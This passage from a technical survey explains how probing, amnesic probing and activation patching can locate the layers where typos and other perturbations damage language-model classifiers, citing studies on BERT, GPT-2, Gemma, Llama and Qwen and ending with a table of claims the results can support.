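|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, based on the distance between tokens | 6 | 2–4 | 6–7 |
| ALiBi, a penalty that grows with distance | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| A learned vector for each position | 5 | 6–11 | 12–18 |

Their explanation is that rotary encoding lets an attention head pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned position vectors must first compute which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus. GPT-J uses rotary encoding and needed two blocks, while GPT-Neo uses learned vectors and needed six. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

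Models also differ in which layers recover words when text is split further, into single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models correctly spelt questions in this form. It counted a word as recovered if the word was among the five best matches for any hidden state in the text. Gemma-2-9B recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter early on and most of the rest much later.

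| Model | Words recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost on easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 35.8 points |

Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama by this measure but lost almost no accuracy, so recovery rates aren't a reliable way to compare model families. The timing of recovery may matter more. Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the hidden states of its characters, in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started at an early layer but hardly at all when they started at a late one. Starting early also changes more layers, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the small effect of starting late suggests that the model has already used the word's identity by then. Damage that a probe finds at a misspelt word's position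 in a late layer may therefore have little effect on the answer.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues studied real misspellings and looked at single neurons, the units inside the feed-forward layers. They scored each neuron $n$ by

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where each $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on one version of the text. A neuron scores highly only if it is more active on misspelt words than on both intact and artificially split ones. They called the top 0.5% *typo neurons*.

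With one typo per definition, Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth, and all three families had many in the layers between. When the text contained 16 typos, Gemma 2 had more typo neurons in its late layers. Because their distribution varies with the model family and the number of typos, these neurons don't identify a single depth at which language models handle typos.

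It is also unclear whether the neurons repair anything. The table shows how accurately Gemma 2 2B named a word from its definition after the researchers switched neurons off.

| Neurons switched off | Clean text | One typo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Random 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Switching off typo neurons lowered accuracy by 14 points more than switching off random neurons, on both clean and misspelt text. Only three of the ten models tested, all versions of Qwen 2.5, lost more accuracy on misspelt text than on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that typo neurons also help with general grammar and word structure, which seems right. They also acknowledge that their score can't distinguish neurons that fix typos from neurons that typos disrupt. The two larger Gemma models had more typo neurons in their early layers when they got the answer wrong.

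The evidence on attention heads is weaker. The heads whose behaviour changed most on misspelt text tended to spread their attention more widely, which could mean that they use context to identify the word. In Gemma 2 2B, switching them off did more harm than switching off random heads, but in the 9B and 27B versions it did less. One of these heads in the 9B model normally tracks sentence boundaries, and the paper concludes that the typo had simply disrupted it.

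### Detecting a typo is different from losing the answer

A layer can clearly distinguish misspelt text from clean text without having lost what the model needs for its task. A study of Korean typos allows a direct comparison of the two. Korean writing groups letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and a slip on the keyboard can change a letter inside a block or leave one stranded outside it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, made such errors in exam questions and chose the most typo-sensitive layer of four models by a separation score:

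$$J(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{typo}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}{V_{\text{typo}} + V_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean hidden state of the last token at layer $\ell$, and $V$ is the variance summed over all its dimensions. The score is high when misspelt and clean texts form compact, well-separated groups. It peaked at layer 10 in EXAONE-2.4B, layer 9 in EXAONE-7.8B and A.X-3.1-Light, and layer 18 in Qwen3-4B.

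A logistic regression at the chosen layer could then detect types of typo that were not in its training data, with an average AUC between 0.905 and 0.943. Different types of typo therefore seem to affect the layer's representations in similar ways. But this probe predicts whether a text contains a typo, not the task's label.

Separation scores and accuracy losses measure very different things, as shown by these figures for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five levels of severity.

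| Perturbation | Separation score | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap letters within a syllable | 0.112 | 4.1 points |
| Repeat a letter | 0.055 | 1.3 points |
| Replace a letter with a neighbouring key | 0.023 | 3.7 points |
| Delete a syllable's final consonant | 0.020 | 4.2 points |
| Delete spaces | 0.001 | 0.1 points |

Repeating a letter separated the texts more than twice as much as deleting a final consonant, but reduced accuracy less than a third as much. The two ranked in the same order in all four models. A likely reason for the difference is that a repeated letter leaves the original syllable intact and adds a conspicuous stray letter. Deleting a final consonant produces another valid syllable, so the text looks more normal but the word has changed. The comparison is rough because the scores and accuracies come from different question sets, but the gap is large.

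Lee and Lee make the same distinction in a different way. They compared the shift that typos cause with the difference between clean questions that the models answered correctly and those they got wrong. Misspelt questions moved in a separate direction, and they moved similarly whether or not the model answered correctly. That similarity is the informative result, because Lee and Lee defined the direction using the misspelt questions, which guaranteed some movement along it.

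So a separation score can't replace a label probe's accuracy drop, but it could help explain it. If all misspelt texts shift in the same way, the probe may only need a new threshold.

### What to expect in small finetuned classifiers

The basic merging process probably exists in the GPT-2 used for GLUE. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used only the weights of the 12-block version's first attention layer to calculate how strongly each token draws attention from each other token. In one head, "iens" was paired most strongly with "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". That head generally favoured pairs that are common in real text. The position vectors also steer attention towards nearby tokens.

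This may help explain why typos are harder than splits. The fragments of a misspelt word are often a rare combination, so the head would be less likely to connect them.

The models connect a word's pieces in the first block but need more blocks to finish merging them. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, GPT-2 Large (36 blocks) and GPT-2 XL (48 blocks) both needed eight blocks to merge two-piece words. For four-piece words, Large needed 16 and XL needed 18. GPT-2 small has only 12 blocks, so either it merges pieces faster than the larger models or it never finishes merging badly fragmented words. Its size is therefore a reason to doubt that typos affect only its first few layers.

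Less is known about BERT and T5, because none of these studies includes them. Their encoders use attention in both directions, so a representation of the whole word could form at any of its pieces, and reading only the last piece might miss it. BERT uses learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does, which might slow the merging of pieces into a word. T5 uses distances between tokens instead, which might speed it up.

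Finetuning probably leaves much of this processing in place, since Merchant and colleagues found that it mainly changes BERT's top layers. The rates at which large models recover misspelt words are less likely to apply to small models, which perform worse on damaged words. With one typo per definition, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of Tsuji and colleagues' questions correctly and Llama 3.2 1B only 69%. On character-by-character input, Gemma-2-2B lost 34 points and Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so it may recover far fewer misspelt words than Llama2-7B does. The layers with the most typo neurons and the layer numbers from the Korean study vary too much between models to support predictions about BERT or GPT-2.

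None of this work measures how well a finetuned classifier's label can be read from misspelt text at each layer. One could do that with three damaged copies of each film review: one with a typo in an important word, one without that word, and one with the words in a different order. Probes on token averages should then give different curves:

- For typos, accuracy should drop at layer 0 and partly recover over the blocks that merge the pieces.
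- For dropped words, it should also drop at layer 0, but with less recovery, because the model has only the context to go on.
- For reordered words, there should be little drop at layer 0 and more in later layers, at least in reviews whose label depends on word order.

These differences may be harder to see at the read position. Applying Kaplan and colleagues' readout to the misspelt words would help explain the probes' failures. If the probes failed mostly on reviews whose misspelt word never became recognisable, failed merging would be a likely cause. If they failed equally often on the other reviews, a later step would be a more likely cause.

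## Testing whether the located layer causes the error

A probe may fail on misspelt text at layer 8 even if the finetuned model doesn't use the information the probe detects, in which case the failure doesn't explain the model's errors. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the answer changes.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use or miss information that it does. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, although interventions pointed mainly to layer 5. In BAGEL, another such model, a probe did well only in certain layers, but changing the hidden states along the single direction tested had no effect.

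A probe's weights don't show whether the layer causes the error either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler components) to split the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements into features. Deleting the features best aligned with the probe rarely changed the model's answers. Deleting features chosen partly by their activity changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many.

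### Removing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it. They removed one linguistic property at a time from the final hidden states of pretrained BERT-base and measured how well it could still predict words. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and deleted the classifier's direction $w$ from every hidden state:

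$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

After one direction is deleted, another classifier may still find the property along a different one. The researchers therefore repeated the deletion until no classifier did more than one point better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, but this was easy because the words were visible in its input.

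| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
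| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. They suggest that BERT had finished using it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction, though six is a small sample.

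They also removed properties from one layer at a time. Probes could predict the coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did by far the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes predicted the property best near the final layers. Ranking layers by how well probes predict a property can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much the model uses it.

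#### Objections to removal

Removing a property from a hidden state can also remove much other information. Deleting grammatical relations took 738 directions out of a hidden state with 768 numbers, so it is not surprising that BERT stopped working. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property.

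Mean projection deletes only one direction per class, calculated from the average hidden states. Using it to remove grammatical relations lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 79%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 87%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87 points.

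Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for one property often puts some weight on features of a correlated property, even when it could reach 100% accuracy without them. Deleting the probe's direction then damages information about both properties.

In their main illustration, a classifier predicts a person's profession without using gender. Each hidden state has two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. An ideal gender probe would have weights (0, 2), but the trained one has (1, 2). Two people with the same profession have the states (1, 3) and (1, −3). Removing the trained probe's direction changes these to (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1), so the classifier now gives the two people different professions. Its accuracy falls, and someone using amnesic probing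 would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

Linear removal can also miss information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, probably because later blocks could rebuild it from nonlinear traces or from other words.

The most useful property to delete may be the presence of a typo. If all misspelt texts shift in a similar direction, as they did in the Korean study, one can delete that direction at the read position and check whether the model's answers improve. Each text appears in a clean and a misspelt version with the same label, so typos don't correlate with labels. This only partly answers Kumar and colleagues' objection, because they found some damage at every level of correlation. The test should therefore also show that accuracy on clean text stays the same after the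 deletion and that deleting a random direction doesn't help.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies whole hidden states from the clean run into the perturbed run, so it doesn't require naming a property. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention as other names for the method.

For a finetuned classifier with two labels, let the score $s$ be the model's output for the correct label minus its output for the wrong one, before softmax. The answer is correct when $s$ is positive.

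1. Choose pairs of clean and perturbed texts with the same number of tokens, where the model is right on the clean text and wrong on the perturbed one.
2. Run the clean text. Save its hidden states at every layer and position, and its score $s_{\text{clean}}$.
3. Run the perturbed text and save its score $s_{\text{pert}}$.
4. Run the perturbed text again. When the chosen layer is finished, overwrite the hidden state at the chosen position with the clean one, and let the remaining blocks run as usual. This gives $s_{\text{patch}}$.
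5. Compute the share of the difference that the patch restored:

$$\frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{pert}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{pert}}}$$

6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and every group of positions of interest.

Patching 500 pairs at 13 layers and three groups of positions takes 19,500 extra runs, which is manageable for models as small as BERT-base. In GPT-2 and T5, the layer-12 patch should go in before the final normalisation.

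Suppose the clean score is 3, the perturbed score is −1 and the patched score is 1. The patch restored 50% of the difference, which was enough to make the answer correct again. A report should give both results. The share restored also depends on the scale. As probabilities of the correct label, the same three scores are 95%, 27% and 73%, and the share restored is 68%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric can change which parts of a model look important.

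The share is unstable when the perturbation barely changed the score. For example, with a clean score of 3.0, a perturbed score of 2.9 and a patched score of 2.7, the share is (2.7 − 2.9) / (3.0 − 2.9) = −200%. Averaging the numerator and the denominator over all texts before dividing prevents a few such cases from dominating the result.

### What the architecture guarantees

Some results of patching follow from the design of the model and would be the same for any perturbation.

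In BERT and GPT-2, each block takes only the previous layer's hidden states as input. Patching every position at a layer with its clean hidden state therefore gives the later blocks the same input as in the clean run. This restores 100% of the clean output whichever layer is patched, so it can't show which layer causes the error.

Patching only BERT's classification token restores nothing at layer 0, where its hidden state is the same for both texts, and everything at layer 12, because the output layer uses no other position. Patching only the misspelt word restores everything at layer 0, where it is the only difference between the two texts, and nothing at layer 12. The invented numbers below show what a study might find at the layers in between.

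| Layer | Patch the misspelt word | Patch the classification token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 85% | 4% |
| 6 | 35% | 30% |
| 9 | 8% | 82% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% |

The endpoints are fixed, so only the values between them are evidence. Most of the harmful difference leaves the misspelt word between layers 3 and 6 and reaches the classification token between layers 6 and 9. At layer 6, the shares restored by the two patches add up to only 65%, so other words probably carry part of the difference by then. However, the shares needn't add up to 100%, because the later blocks are nonlinear.

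GPT-2 follows the same pattern, with the last token in place of the classification token. The exception is a typo in the last token itself, which cannot affect earlier positions, so patching that token restores 100% at every layer.

T5's decoder behaves differently because each of its blocks also attends to the encoder's output. After a patch at the first decoder position, later decoder blocks still use information from the perturbed text, which can bring back some of the damage. Although the decoder has only this one position, patching it is guaranteed to remove all the damage only if the patch is applied after the last decoder block. Replacing the encoder's whole output with the clean one always removes all the damage, because the decoder gets information about the text only from the encoder. Supplying the clean encoder output to some decoder blocks and the perturbed output to the rest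 can show which blocks take in the damage.

#### A state is not a block

If patching the hidden state at layer 6 restores the answer, the perturbation changed that state in a way that contributes to the error. But the hidden state is a running sum, so any of blocks 1 to 6 may have contributed to the change. A test of block 6 alone would replace only the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers with their unperturbed values and leave the rest of the sum perturbed. Busigin and Pinter used this kind of patch to separate the roles of attention and feed-forward layers in merging word fragments. Even if this restores the answer, block 6 may be working normally on bad input, so it is safer to write "the error passes through block 6" than "block 6 fails".

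### When the token counts differ

Patching by position requires both texts to have the same number of tokens. If a typo splits a word into more tokens, the later words shift, and copying the hidden state at position 8 in one text to position 8 in the other would replace one word's hidden state with a different word's. Several workarounds exist, but all are imperfect.

- Keep only the pairs with equal token counts. This is the cleanest comparison, but it leaves out most typos that break a word into fragments, which may be the most harmful ones.
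- Patch only the read position, which exists in both versions. This works well for BERT's classification token and T5's first decoder position. In GPT-2, the last token may have a different position number in the two texts, so the patched state brings the wrong number with it.
- Take the clean states from a correctly spelt text with an artificially split word, such as the "y / oung" control described earlier. The token counts then match, and the patch tests the effect of the wrong letters without the effect of splitting.
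- Match words instead of positions, and copy the state of the whole word into its last fragment. The other fragments have no counterpart, and in BERT and GPT-2 the position numbers of later words still differ.

When a word is deleted, the perturbed text has no position for that word to patch. Replacing the word with an unknown-word marker, as Schiappa and colleagues do, would keep the position, but this is a different perturbation from deletion and may affect different layers.

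### Sufficient, necessary and specific

Copying clean states into a perturbed run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising. The reverse, noising, copies perturbed states into a clean run and tests whether the clean states were necessary for the answer.

Patching clean hidden states into the perturbed run can give different results from patching perturbed states into the clean run. Suppose a review contains both "thrilling" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive label. If typos corrupt both words, restoring one word's hidden state corrects the label, but corrupting one word's state in the clean review doesn't change it. If the label depends on "not" and "good" together, corrupting either word's state can change the label, while restoring only one may not correct it. Running the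 patches in both directions helps to distinguish these cases.

If a single patch has no effect, that is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter. Yu and colleagues added noise to layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, where their probe for previously seen documents did best, and the probe score fell by only 0.001. Adding noise to layers 25 to 31 together lowered it by 0.021, which is still small. The score measures how well a classifier detects those documents, so even the larger drop doesn't show that the model's answers depend on these layers.

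Patching in the state from the clean version of a review can also restore the correct answer without restoring anything specific to that review's text. In a late layer, the classification token's state may contain little besides the label, so the state from any positive review might make the output positive. Patching in a state from a different review with the same label controls for this.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They rewrote multiple-choice questions in ways meant to preserve the task. In Qwen3-32B, they then shifted one attention output at the last token from its value for the rewritten question towards its value for the original, which corrected 16 of 37 errors. Shifts of the same size taken from other questions with the same answer letter corrected the error in 10 of 148 attempts, and random shifts never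 did. The correction was therefore mostly specific to the question.

The errors were less stable. Hu and colleagues presented the answer options in four orders, and 28 of the 32 harmful rewrites caused an error in only one order. An error that depends on the order of the options may not have a fixed location. Hu and colleagues also point out that patching one position is not the same as changing the input, since all the other positions still feed into the later layers.

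Multiplying the difference between the clean and perturbed states by the gradient of the score approximates patching with less compute, because a single backward pass gives an estimate of every patch's effect. The approximation assumes that the score changes linearly, which is least accurate for large perturbations. In Hu and colleagues' work, an estimate of this kind from the middle of Qwen3-32B predicted which rewrites would cause errors with an AUC of 0.68. The model's margin on the original question, with no information about the rewrite, reached 0.87. In typo studies too, some reviews are so close to the decision boundary that almost any typo will change the model's prediction.

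### How models recover from corrupted text

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) is the most relevant patching study for this question. It examines how a model can still give the right answer when its input is damaged. Garg and Beck tested five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families on science, common-sense and reading comprehension questions. They also trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no feed-forward parts, to continue number sequences.

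For the chat models, Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced words with common ones such as "the", shuffled the letters inside words or inserted irrelevant sentences, affecting between 10% and 100% of the text. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, shuffling letters did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. Garg and Beck call all these changes label-preserving because the answer options were left intact. But at 50% deletion, a question about which skin surface produces the most heat ends with "skin will the?", which hardly anyone could answer except by guessing from the options. Missing information therefore probably caused some of the failures.

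#### Where patching has an effect

They patched the damaged positions and the intact positions separately and measured the average change in the correct answer's score per position. After the first block of the 10-layer model, the effect was about 20 times larger at the damaged positions. By the fourth or fifth block, it was larger at the intact positions. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position, from which the model makes its prediction. The chat models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied by task.

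Part of this shift is guaranteed, as in the BERT example, because the damaged positions contain the entire difference before the first block and only the final position matters after the last one. Intact positions also came to matter more than damaged ones in between, even when Garg and Beck left out the final position, and this is the informative part. It shows that the effects of damage or its repair spread through the surrounding text before reaching the answer. How early this happens in the chat models is less certain because Garg and Beck patched only about every fifth layer. They also measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, so a patch that made the answer worse counted as much as one that helped.

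Only texts with replaced words or shuffled letters were suitable for patching, and only when the perturbation did not change the token count. This excludes misspelt texts whose typos added or removed tokens.

To test whether one layer's attention was necessary, Garg and Beck made all eight heads in a layer of the 10-layer model attend equally to all available positions. With 30% of the numbers corrupted, accuracy was 65% when averaged over the ten layers, compared with 67% without this change. This suggests that no single layer was essential, but the average could hide one that mattered.

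#### Detecting damage and predicting failure

Linear probes on the chat models distinguished damaged text from clean text almost perfectly, starting at the earliest layers, with AUCs of about 0.96 to 1.00. Predicting whether the model would answer a damaged question wrongly was harder, with a probe on the final position after the first block reaching a mean AUC of 0.78. This is consistent with the Korean typo study, where the most detectable errors were not the most harmful.

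The 0.78 score comes from texts with different amounts of damage. Heavier damage causes more failures, so a probe that only estimated the amount of damage would score above chance. If versions of the same question appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could also have learned which questions are hard. The result doesn't show that the first block causes the failures, but it is still useful in practice. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the setting, and most of the flagged inputs did fail.

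Training probes on the results of patching can link them more closely to causes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did this with states from a model's written reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the patches produced the right answer, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, 28% did. Linear probes could predict which patches would succeed, with mean AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80. A typo study could train a probe to predict for which misspelt reviews a patch at a given layer will correct the model's error.

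### Outputs, similarity and patching in the same model

*How Perturbations Propagate* compares three kinds of evidence in GPT-2: its outputs, the similarity of its hidden states and the effect of patching its attention heads. It also measures outputs in three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. Even the two output measures disagree. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that must be edited to turn the perturbed output into the clean one.

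| Perturbation | Loss per token (3.9 on clean text) | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 7.4 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 5.4 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.0 | 0.39 |

Random tokens raised the loss most, while random characters changed the generated text most. The loss fell from 7.2 to 6.7 when the rate of random characters increased from 30% to 50%, possibly because heavily damaged text breaks into single characters, which are easier to guess than whole words.

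The low CKA for character changes and typos is hard to interpret because the tokens no longer line up. Cutting all texts to 128 tokens makes the tables the same size but doesn't realign the tokens.

In the patching experiment, the study replaced the output of each of the 144 attention heads, one at a time, with its clean version and measured the share of the difference restored. It did this only for random tokens and shuffling, which keep the token count fixed. Recovery was greatest for heads with a high copying score, which tend to promote whatever token they attend to. The rank correlation between copying score and recovery in loss was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. In a separate analysis, the correlation remained clearly positive after accounting for the head's layer and the size of its weights. The paper acknowledges that these heads may still be influential in general,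 for reasons other than copying.

For typos, the study therefore reports output scores and a CKA value of uncertain meaning, but no patching results, so it can't show which layers of GPT-2 cause the errors that typos produce.

### The best layer to repair may be somewhere else

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating an error helps to fix it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", then restored clean feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Next, they edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer.

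The layers where restoring helped most were not the best ones to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the patching result and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures make the case look stronger than it is. Editing succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so patching had little variation left to explain. But in Hase and colleagues' experiments with other editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and patching still added at most 3.2 points.

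One of those goals, training the model to give the right answer even though the subject was noisy, closely resembles repairing a typo. Patching predicted success best for this goal, yet it explained only about 3% more of the variation. Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. They still consider patching informative about where a model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, which is a different question from where to intervene.

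The same caution applies to finetuned classifiers. If patching shows that the harmful difference reaches BERT's classification token at layer 8, teaching an earlier layer to handle fragments may work better than retraining layer 8. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, the repair add-on did the most harm in the layers that patching identified. Garg and Beck instead finetuned all the weights of their 10-layer model on sequences with half the numbers corrupted. The corruption rate at which the model still got half its answers right rose from 40% to 90%, and it performed almost as well on clean sequences as before.

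### What to claim

Probing and patching results are comparable only if they use the same texts and the same token position. The useful comparison is between the layers where the probe drop rises and those where the restored share rises. Agreement at BERT's last layer, for example, is uninformative because patching the classification token there always restores the original prediction fully. It is best to decide in advance how large the probe drop and restored share must be to count, and to report margins of error for both.

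As a rule, probing gives evidence of what information can be read from a hidden state, and patching that state gives evidence of what the model uses, but only patching a single block's contribution gives evidence about that block.

| Result | Reasonable claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe drop and the restored share rise over the same layers, and states from other texts with the same label restore less | By these layers, this position carries damage that causes errors | Patch the contribution of each block in that range |
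| Probe accuracy drops, but patching restores little | The label is harder to read here, but there is no evidence that this state alone causes the errors | Patch more positions or several layers together, in both directions |
| Patching restores a lot, but probe accuracy hardly drops | This state carries damage that causes errors, in a form that the label probe misses | Probe for something else, such as the identity of the misspelt word |
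| The token counts differ, so no valid patch exists | The label is harder to read at this layer, and the cause is unknown | Patch the read position, the pairs of equal length or the split-word control, and limit the claim to those cases |
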